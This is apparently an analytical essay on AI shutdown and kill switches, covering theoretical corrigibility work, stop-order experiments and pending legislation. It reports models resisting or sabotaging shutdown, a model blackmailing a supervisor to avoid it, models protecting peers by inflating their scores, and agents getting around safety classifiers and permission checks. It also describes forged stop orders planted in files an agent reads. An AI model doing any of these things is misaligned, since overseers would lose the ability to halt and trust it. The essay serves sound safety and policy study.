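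Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) describes the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Its three theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

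Thorstad sets out the six assumptions of the first theorem. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better result, and it doesn't mind if one outcome in a gamble is swapped for another that it considers equally good. It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. Finally, it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to follow one.

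The agent would leave the button alone if it were exactly indifferent between stopping and carrying on, but a small improvement in either option can end that indifference. Suppose the invoice agent is indifferent between stopping at noon with 20 invoices done and working until evening to finish 30. If it could finish 31 by evening instead, it would prefer to carry on, and so would have a reason to resist shutdown.

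Thornley therefore proposes *incomplete* preferences. The agent still prefers 31 invoices to 30 by evening, but has no preference between any result at noon and any result in the evening. Adding an invoice to the evening total doesn't change that, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer the evening result. More generally, the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length, so the prospect of a longer run gives it no reason to resist shutdown.

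Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in 2026, in experiments that Thorstad describes. Their agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could lengthen a run by stepping on a button that delayed shutdown. The reward shrank when an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The researchers scored *neutrality* by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the possible lengths:

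*neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)*

When a run can have two possible lengths, an agent scores 0 if it always chooses the longer one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. The researchers scored *usefulness* as the share of the available coins an agent collected in a run of its chosen length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that such an agent can score perfectly on usefulness and still do much less than it could. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent takes the long run and collects 100, while a perfectly neutral agent collects an average of 50.5. Raising the long run's reward widens this gap without limit. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The loss may be smaller outside a grid, where an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it runs and can do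 well at every length that might occur. But the agent would still have no reason to avoid an accidental shutdown that its operator didn't want.

Thorstad also questions whether the first theorem describes the situation that matters. A dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk wants to eat it, but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. A request to shut down could change an AI system's preferences in the same way. The request is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and a system that cares about people's wishes will consider ignoring it bad in itself.

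That is a plausible account of a well-trained system, and it weakens any claim that resistance is inevitable. But it is of little use to an operator designing a kill switch, because one reason to have the switch is that the training may have failed. Thornley's design is meant to secure obedience even if the system does not care about anyone's wishes. Whether that is worth the loss in performance depends on how likely the system is to resist without it.

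### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that the difficulty comes from using a single reward total. Nayebi considers environments where an agent earns nothing after it shuts down, can tamper with its own reward to make it permanently higher, and earns a little in some situations that people would consider catastrophic. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across all such environments.

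Nayebi's agent has five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding changes that are hard to reverse, and doing the task. Their weights differ enough that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait.

In the second case of the off-switch game, overriding the fallible human gained 1.1 points, since acting was worth 8.5 and deferring 7.4. When the task is worth at most 20 points either way, weights of 84, 43, 42, 41 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The waiting score, which has the weight of 84, is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission. Overriding would therefore lose the agent 168 points on that score and gain it 1.1 on the task, so the agent waits.

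It also waits when the human is wrong, and so gives up the 1.1 points. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible or beneficial without being both. The theorem guarantees that people don't lose out on average only if the overseer always switches the agent off when the available information favours shutdown, and if shutdown itself does no harm on average. The second condition may not hold for equipment that is dangerous to stop abruptly.

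The guarantee weakens if the agent learns its scores imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the chance of failure in a single decision is at most a constant times the error in learning and planning. With the weights above, guaranteeing a chance below 1% requires a combined error below 0.006 points, while the waiting score alone ranges over 168 points. Wider gaps between the weights would reduce the constant but also magnify any error in the heavily weighted scores. A second theorem extends the approach to long tasks and to agents that create other agents, again with a limit on the probability of failure.

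Nayebi also considers an attacker who can rewrite the agent. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary rewritten agent will ever violate the safety conditions. Checking is feasible over a fixed, limited period, so an operator could certify the agent's behaviour for that period but not indefinitely.

### Motive and mechanism

Theorists mostly ask whether a system has a motive to interfere with a working shutdown button, while engineers mostly assume that motive and ask whether the button works. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* makes a similar distinction between *delivery*, whether a stop signal reaches an agent, and *compliance*, whether the agent then stops. Its tests ensure that the signal arrives, so they measure only compliance.

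The theories try to secure compliance by different means. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), safe interruptibility works through the learning rule, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning through the game between human and machine, and corrigibility through the utility function. The paper's own model, in which a machine learns to care for others, leaves the switch outside the function that represents care. All of these approaches still require someone to build a working switch.

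Soares and colleagues call it straightforward to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. That is true of one program on one computer, but OpenAI needed ten days to find its last running checkpoint. Engineering can provide some of what theory has struggled to guarantee. A parent agent with no incentive to make its sub-agents stoppable is less of a problem if the harness records every sub-agent and can cancel it. Carey's hard-coded stop is reliable only if the system can't bypass it, so it matters that every action passes through a gate outside the agent.

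Engineers need the theory because a system with a motive to avoid shutdown may keep looking for a way past the gate. They also need it because no gate can fully separate the agent from the person who decides when to close it. That person relies on the agent's messages and the results of its work, so if the agent gains by staying on, it has a reason to reassure them. The conditions against manipulation in Soares and colleagues' definition and the truthfulness score in Nayebi's are meant to address this problem.

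Using the switch during training can also affect what the system learns. If halted runs earn less reward, a system may learn to avoid the behaviour that led to the halt, or it may learn to avoid being noticed. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving halted runs out of the training data can also bias learning, so excluding them doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A developer that expects to stop training runs should decide beforehand how the learning algorithm will treat the halted runs.

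## Do current models stop when told to?

Researchers can test whether a model obeys a stop order by giving it a task, telling it to stop partway through and counting how often it stops. The results depend heavily on how the order is worded and whether the model can tell who sent it.

### Palisade's experiments

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known early tests in 2025. A model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, it received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

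In the first round, the researchers warned the models that a shutdown message might come and asked them to allow it. According to Macao News, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude complied, but OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown "at least once".

Palisade later tested thirteen models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

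Critics objected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the models had also been told to finish the problems and had not been told which instruction took priority. Palisade responded with stricter wording. Telling Grok 4 to allow shutdown even if its task was unfinished brought its resistance rate to 67%, and adding that this took priority over "literally any other instruction" brought it to 2%. By contrast, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's rate from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied both the placement and the wording of the instruction, which may explain the difference.

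Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models exactly how to comply, which was to keep running the command. Thorstad reports that this eliminated the resistance. The models complied even when the team told them that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, when a strong drive to survive should have made them resist.

Palisade accepts that ambiguity may contribute but says it "can't be the whole explanation". Palisade's preferred explanation, which Live Science quotes, is that reinforcement learning taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. Palisade had not tested this explanation, but it is compatible with DeepMind's result, because a model trained to finish tasks might still stop if told clearly that stopping comes first.

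Thorstad argues that the study covers a single harmless task and that the problem lies mostly with Grok 4. That is fair for the runs with clear instructions, but o3 and GPT-5 resisted nearly every time in the runs without them. An operator in an emergency may not have time to word the order carefully, and Summer Yue did not when her assistant was deleting her email.

### 63,000 stop requests

*ShutdownMod*, released in October 2026, tests models on more ordinary work. A program cuts off a recorded agent run partway through, inserts a stop request and asks the model under test to respond. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for the sender to be verified. If it tries to continue the task, the program blocks its commands.

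The recordings came from three sources. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix bugs in real software, Terminal-Bench 2 sets them tasks at a computer's command line, and SWE-chat contains sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each and wrote six requests:

- a plain instruction to stop
- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a production failure that needs the agent's computing resources
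- a scheduled shutdown
- a notice that the requesting team has cancelled the task
- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its token budget, with an order to stop

They inserted each request at ten points in each recording and tested seven models, making 63,000 planned tests. A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed or refused the request, or issued more commands for its task. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

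| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model's compliance on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict its compliance on another. Qwen complied with almost every request on SWE-bench but failed to do so more than one time in nine on Terminal-Bench. Differences in interfaces and scoring rules among the three sources may explain some of the gap.

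Non-compliance also varied with the reason given for the stop. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's rate was 27.5% when the reason was a production failure and 2.3% when it was task cancellation. Cancellation produced the lowest overall rate in all three sources, perhaps because it leaves the agent with nothing to finish.

The timing of the request had no consistent effect. On SWE-bench, overall non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of a run to 1.2% in the last, and models more often objected that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9% over the same span, mainly because it called the request suspicious less often. A developer who tests only one request at one point in a run could easily miss a model's worst case.

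### Checking who sent the order

In the main tests, a model could check whether a stop request was genuine. Its instructions identified the trusted operator's signing key, and the controlling program signed each request with that key. If the model asked, the program verified the signature and reported the result. The model still had to decide whether to stop.

The researchers first ran the six requests on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench as plain text, with no trusted operator and no signature. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance fell from 23.0% in those runs to 0.0% with the signature protocol for Fable 5, and from 47.5% to 11.7% for Qwen.

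These figures exaggerate the improvement, because the two sets of runs were scored differently. Replies that contained neither a decision nor further work on the task counted as non-compliant only in the runs without the protocol. The table gives a fairer comparison for Terminal-Bench by counting every reply that failed to register a stop. Its last column shows the results of a separate test with forged requests.

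| Model | No stop registered, without the protocol | No stop registered, with the protocol | Forged requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 26.1% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5.9% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 6.1% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.6% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 28.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.2% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 |

Fable 5 still improves considerably by this measure, but DeepSeek gets much worse. In 20% of its responses with the protocol, DeepSeek neither made a decision nor continued the task. This is less dangerous than continuing, but an operator waiting for the model to confirm its shutdown would get no answer.

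The signature may not explain the improvement, because the protocol also added instructions on how to respond and a reminder in every request. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol verified only 7% of requests on Terminal-Bench but registered a stop 99.7% of the time.

Some models refused or postponed the shutdown even after the program had confirmed the signature. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after a successful check. This share is high partly because models checked most requests there. About 1.1% of responses after a successful check were non-compliant, compared with about 2.0% of other responses. On SWE-bench, Kimi once verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

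Other failures to stop may have come from choosing the wrong command. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the researchers could classify, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing. An operator would still have to deal with a session that had not ended.

### Obeying a forged order

Agents read a lot of text that their operators didn't write. To test whether such text could stop them, the researchers planted the overseer's emergency halt in files and database results that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The agents should have ignored it, but Gemini obeyed 26 of the 32 planted requests, while Qwen obeyed none.

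Without the signature protocol, Qwen was cautious with genuine requests too, and failed to stop for nearly half of them on the same benchmark. Gemini stopped for almost all the genuine requests but also for most of the forgeries. DeepSeek did fairly well with both kinds of request. However, 32 trials per model are too few to rank the models precisely.

A model that obeys any stop request can be stopped by anyone who can get text into its input. A supplier could hide a stop request in an invoice to keep a customer's AI agent from paying the supplier's competitors. An intruder could use the same trick to switch off an agent that monitors a network for intrusions.

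The researchers did not test these forgeries with the signature protocol, and every signature check that the controlling program accepted on the two benchmarks confirmed a genuine request. The tests therefore don't show what a model would do after a failed check. The signature check also gives no protection if the model stops without using it. It is safer for the controlling program to verify stop orders and end the session itself.

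A forged message saying that the operator has cancelled the shutdown could also persuade an agent to keep going. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5 model.

### The reasons models give

In the runs without the signature protocol, 77% of non-compliant responses contained neither a stop nor an explicit refusal or delay. Usually the agent carried on, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed most of these cases. With the protocol, open refusals and delays made up 17% of non-compliance on SWE-bench, 29% on Terminal-Bench and 70.5% on SWE-chat.

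The researchers used another model to sort the stated reasons for non-compliance in the main tests, though these may not be what caused the behaviour. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%). Most of those responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check to verify requests. Putting the task first accounted for 22.0% on Terminal-Bench and 25.8% on SWE-chat. On SWE-bench, 52.1% of non-compliant responses contained no reason, and in 14.4% the stated reason was that the work was nearly finished.

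Some models responded to a stop order by hurrying to finish. After the token-budget warning, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the runs without the protocol, this warning led to more non-compliance than any other request, and Fable 5 failed to comply with it in 70% of cases on Terminal-Bench. The warning accounted for over half of Fable 5's 23.0% non-compliance rate.

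An operator who relies on a text message should therefore avoid wording that could pass for a deadline. Without the protocol, the overseer's emergency halt worked best, with 3.1% non-compliance on Terminal-Bench compared with 23.7% for the plain instruction to stop. But anyone can claim to be a human overseer, and the researchers used that wording in their forgeries.

### Halting an attacker's agent

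A website's owner might also use text to stop an attacking agent. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* tests such external kill switches with a benchmark called KILLBENCH, first released in November 2025 and since revised to cover newer models.

The benchmark has 550 prompts that direct agents to do harm, including collecting personal information, harassing people and scanning websites for weaknesses. The researchers wrote the prompts in ten styles known to get around models' refusals. They put the defensive text on the second page that each agent visited and recorded whether it stopped immediately, before doing anything harmful. To measure the effect on legitimate users, they also gave an agent 250 harmless tasks on pages with the same text.

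The researchers compared four kinds of text: a command to stop, a legal notice about computer misuse, a string of characters optimised by an algorithm, and AutoGuard. AutoGuard came from an automated search for text that would lead a model to conclude that its task was illegitimate. The first column of results leaves out agents that refused before reaching the text.

| Defensive text | Malicious agents halted at once, average | Harmless tasks completed by GPT-5.2 |
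|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The results behind the averages vary widely. AutoGuard halted 98% of malicious agents in one set of tests where Grok-4.3 could see images of the pages. Across all four kinds of text, the average share halted was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Google's Gemma4.

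Attackers can also prepare for this defence by telling agents in advance to ignore any text that tries to halt them. When the researchers did this, AutoGuard's average fell to 16.4% and the stop command's to 7.7%. Attackers can instead choose a model with its safety training removed. The legal notice halted such a model in only 0.16% of tests, though AutoGuard and the stop command still worked more than a third of the time.

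A more basic problem is that a website using the stop command would also block almost all legitimate agents. The researchers suggest placing the text only where harm is most likely, such as on payment pages or account settings. This would limit the disruption but miss attacks elsewhere on the site. AutoGuard spares more legitimate work than the stop command, but the agent still completed less than a third of what it could do without any defensive text.

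These halt rates are optimistic because the tests measured only whether agents obeyed the text, which a real agent might never read. The researchers ran each test only once and tested harmless tasks on only one model. They also didn't measure whether the agents that kept going succeeded in causing harm. For now, a website's owner would do better to block the agent's connection or account, if the owner can identify it.

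### Preventing the order from coming

An agent could pass all of *ShutdownMod*'s tests and still undermine the switch by persuading its operator never to use it. *ShutdownMod* acknowledges this gap, which exists because its tests begin when the stop request arrives.

In an Anthropic experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that models from several developers behaved like malicious insiders in Anthropic's tests, but that the company had not seen Claude do so in actual use. The blackmail experiment shows that a model can act to prevent its own shutdown, but the scenario was contrived, so it can't show how often this would happen in ordinary work.

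Models may also interfere with another system's shutdown. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* summarises findings in which models protected other models from shutdown, sometimes by inflating their scores, and often without any explicit incentive. A model used to monitor another may therefore give operators no reason to halt it. This is another argument for basing some triggers on simple measurements, such as the number of payments per hour.

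Anthropic's monitoring of real use also found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases in which it started sub-agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic says these cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and were aimed at finishing the user's task. A sub-agent that runs without permission checks may be harder to stop, even though these cases were not attempts to avoid shutdown.

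### When a model recognises a test

Low rates of non-compliance are less reassuring if models can tell they are being tested. To see how obvious the tests were, *ShutdownMod* had two other models rate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stop request included, the average score was 0.948 for SWE-bench, 0.975 for Terminal-Bench and 0.788 for SWE-chat. Transcripts of real use from a separate collection scored 0.807, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural to the judges as real conversations.

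Adding the stop request and the model's response made the SWE-chat recordings look much more suspicious to the judges, though, raising the average score from 0.430 to 0.788. The judges' scores also don't measure what the tested models themselves recognised or whether it changed their behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the stop request as a puzzle to get around, which would make the test overstate resistance.

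The same uncertainty affects developers' own results. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, because OpenAI's agents became dangerous in July by going beyond their task. But Transformer reports that Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated, so it may be pretending to behave well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

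### From test results to running agents

*ShutdownMod* replays recordings, so it is easy to repeat and to apply to new kinds of work. But it tests only whether a model responds by stopping, because no running process ends in a replay. The recordings all involve software work, and the models were pursuing goals that someone had just given them. A model that had developed its own goal during training might resist more.

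Even a low rate of non-compliance can leave many agents running. Suppose a company orders 1,000 instances to stop, and each has a 0.8% chance of not complying, the overall rate on SWE-bench. On average, eight would fail to stop. If the failures were independent, the chance that all 1,000 would stop is:

*(1 − 0.008)^1,000 ≈ 0.03%*

The failure rate would have to be about 0.07% for there to be an even chance that every instance would stop. Even the perfect scores don't establish a rate that low. Fable 5 had no non-compliant responses in nearly 3,000 SWE-chat tests, which would put the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.1% if the tests were independent. But they came from only 50 sessions, so the real uncertainty is greater.

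Failures among running agents may not be independent either, because copies of one model that receive the same order during similar work may all misread it in the same way. Most orders might then stop every agent, but an occasional order might leave hundreds running. The company could send the order again, but each *ShutdownMod* test contained only one stop request, so the results don't show how many of the remaining agents would stop the second time.

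## Who may order a shutdown, and what proof do the rules demand?

Lawmakers proposed several kill-switch rules for AI in 2026, most of them after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The table compares the main measures in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and two older rules on automated trading, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Must a switch exist? | Who may order a stop? | Must anyone test the switch? | Must anyone verify a particular stop? |
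|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Proposed | Yes, at the largest AI companies | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The text names no periodic test | Yes, the government, after an order |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Not yet a bill | Yes, for developers of large systems | State officials, in an emergency | Developers would have to demonstrate it | Left to future legislation |
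| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | The developer | Outside auditors would have checked compliance | No separate duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but postponed | Yes, in "high-risk" systems | The person overseeing the system | Only general testing before sale | No separate duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | No | The European Commission can have a model withdrawn | No | No separate duty |
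| UK kill switch | Rejected by the government | – | – | – | – |
| US market access rule | In force | Not by name, but brokers must be able to block orders | The broker | Yes, a review at least once a year | No separate duty |
| EU rule on algorithmic trading | In force | Yes | The trading firm | Yes, every year | No separate duty |

Article 93, the only AI measure in force, doesn't require a kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act is the only measure in the table that expressly requires someone to check whether a particular stop worked.

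### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 with support from both parties. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face. But the text of the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the attack probably didn't shape its wording.

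The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

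Each company would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as throttling the system or returning to an earlier version, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The binding rules are due 90 days after the bill becomes law, but CISA's voluntary standards for shutting a system down aren't due until day 180. Companies might therefore have to build the switch before they see the government's advice on how to do it.

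The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The other kinds require no proof of harm and include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, this last category could include a coding agent that cheats on its tests. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a full shutdown in such a case.

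A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, operating records, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This requirement is a strength of the bill, because a company's confirmation can be wrong. In July, OpenAI wrongly believed for six days that it had shut down every workload, and a government relying only on the company's confirmation would have accepted the mistake. However, the bill sets no deadline for the government's check and doesn't say what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.

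The law also doesn't require periodic tests of the switch. The Secretary might add that requirement by rule, but the text requires verification only when an order is issued, so the first full trial of a company's switch could be a real emergency. The law also doesn't count a failure to comply as a violation if a technical defect caused it and the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tested its switch could therefore discover the defect when the switch failed, repair it and perhaps avoid a penalty.

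The fines are otherwise up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which includes disobeying an order. At the higher maximum, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from the system for a company at the revenue threshold.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date.

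Independent researchers and the public couldn't audit the switch as the government could, and they would learn little about whether an order had worked. The bill exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit. It requires a report to Congress on the incident, the actions ordered and the company involved, but the report doesn't have to include the result of the verification.

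### Would the bill have covered the July attack?

The bill might not have covered the incident its sponsors cited. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, since under the bill red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment. But a company facing a fine of $20 million a day would surely contest that.

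Nearly all the agents also ran on an unreleased research model. The bill defines a covered company by a system the company offers to others and earns money from. It is unclear from the text whether the duties would extend to an unreleased model at the same company, although the Secretary could settle this in the yearly update.

The gap matters because models may be most dangerous before release, when developers have removed some safeguards to measure the models' capabilities. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA covers incidents during training and evaluation, but it gives nobody the power to order a shutdown.

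Feldgoise and colleagues list two related bills, S. 5417 in the Senate and one that Representative Tom Kean introduced in the House. None of these bills has become law. Any that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### California's second attempt

California nearly required a kill switch in 2024. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 1047 would have made developers of the most advanced models build in a way to shut them down and submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes how he revived the idea after the summer's incidents.

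California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on whether several changes to the law would be feasible and effective. One change would require developers to build a kill switch into their most advanced models and have an independent organisation check "on an ongoing basis" that it works. This proposal is close to the definition of an auditable switch and goes further than the federal bill, but the order itself didn't create a kill switch or require companies to build one.

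On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown of AI models in an emergency, and that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the plan includes several layers of intervention rather than one on-off switch. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.

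According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state's power would apply only when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The federal bill is broader because it would let the Secretary give an order even to a company that was already cooperating.

Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A bill would need to turn the order's phrase "on an ongoing basis" into a schedule, because a switch that works in January may no longer work in June if engineers have changed the systems around it.

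Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, because they want the laboratories to keep working with them. The panel proposed licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lose their independence. It also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations, so that companies don't choose their own examiners. The licensing system is still being built, and Newsom's order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements for independent verification organisations.

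Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Europe and Britain

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement is a good one, and the American bill has no equivalent. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. The invoice company's agent and most coding assistants probably wouldn't qualify as high-risk.

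Companies don't have to comply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the Act will require general testing before a system goes on sale but no regular drills of the stop function.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and agents, to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

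This power applies to products on the market, and it works more like a recall of faulty cars than an emergency stop. Before the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk, for example, it must evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated cause for concern. That could take far longer than the few hours in which an agent can do damage. Withdrawing a model from the market also wouldn't necessarily stop copies that its developer runs internally, and the Article doesn't require anyone to build a switch in advance.

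*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline quotes the argument that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". A British minister can't shut down a server in Texas, but a domestic power could reach agents that British companies run on British machines. The argument is stronger against a British halt on AI development than against a power to stop a particular agent.

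### Voluntary guidance

Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, US organisations should have mechanisms and named people ready to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have written a profile that applies the framework to agents. Stanford Law School criticised the profile in the article that warned about agents writing their own policy, arguing that a kill switch offers little protection if the agent can change the rules that govern it.

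The criticism also applies to the laws and bills above. Article 14 calls for a stop button and the AI Kill Switch Act for a "technical capability", but neither explicitly requires the control to be beyond the agent's reach. A company could satisfy the wording with a switch that runs on the same machines and under the same credentials as the agents it is supposed to stop. The detailed rules and technical standards would have to prohibit such a switch.

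### What trading firms already have to do

Financial regulators faced a similar problem years earlier, when software began to trade faster than people could follow. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or let customers do so through them. These brokers must have controls that block orders above set limits, and must keep direct and exclusive control over them. Each broker must review how well the controls work at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

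The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router ran out of control in 2012, and the SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight. Knight's reviews had missed the weakness, which shows that requiring a firm to review its controls does not ensure that the reviews will find the flaws.

The EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, in force since 2018, are more specific. They require *kill functionality*, meaning a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it is connected to. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. OpenAI's responders lacked the equivalent information on 19 July.

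Under the same rules, a firm's compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to contact someone who does. Every year the firm must review its algorithms and controls and test its business continuity plans, including its policy for using the kill function. It must also check each year that its systems can handle twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months. The firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

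AI legislators could copy much of this. They could also learn from the limit on the kill function, which covers only *unexecuted* orders. An executed trade has passed its commit point, so the firm has to deal with the consequences in another way.

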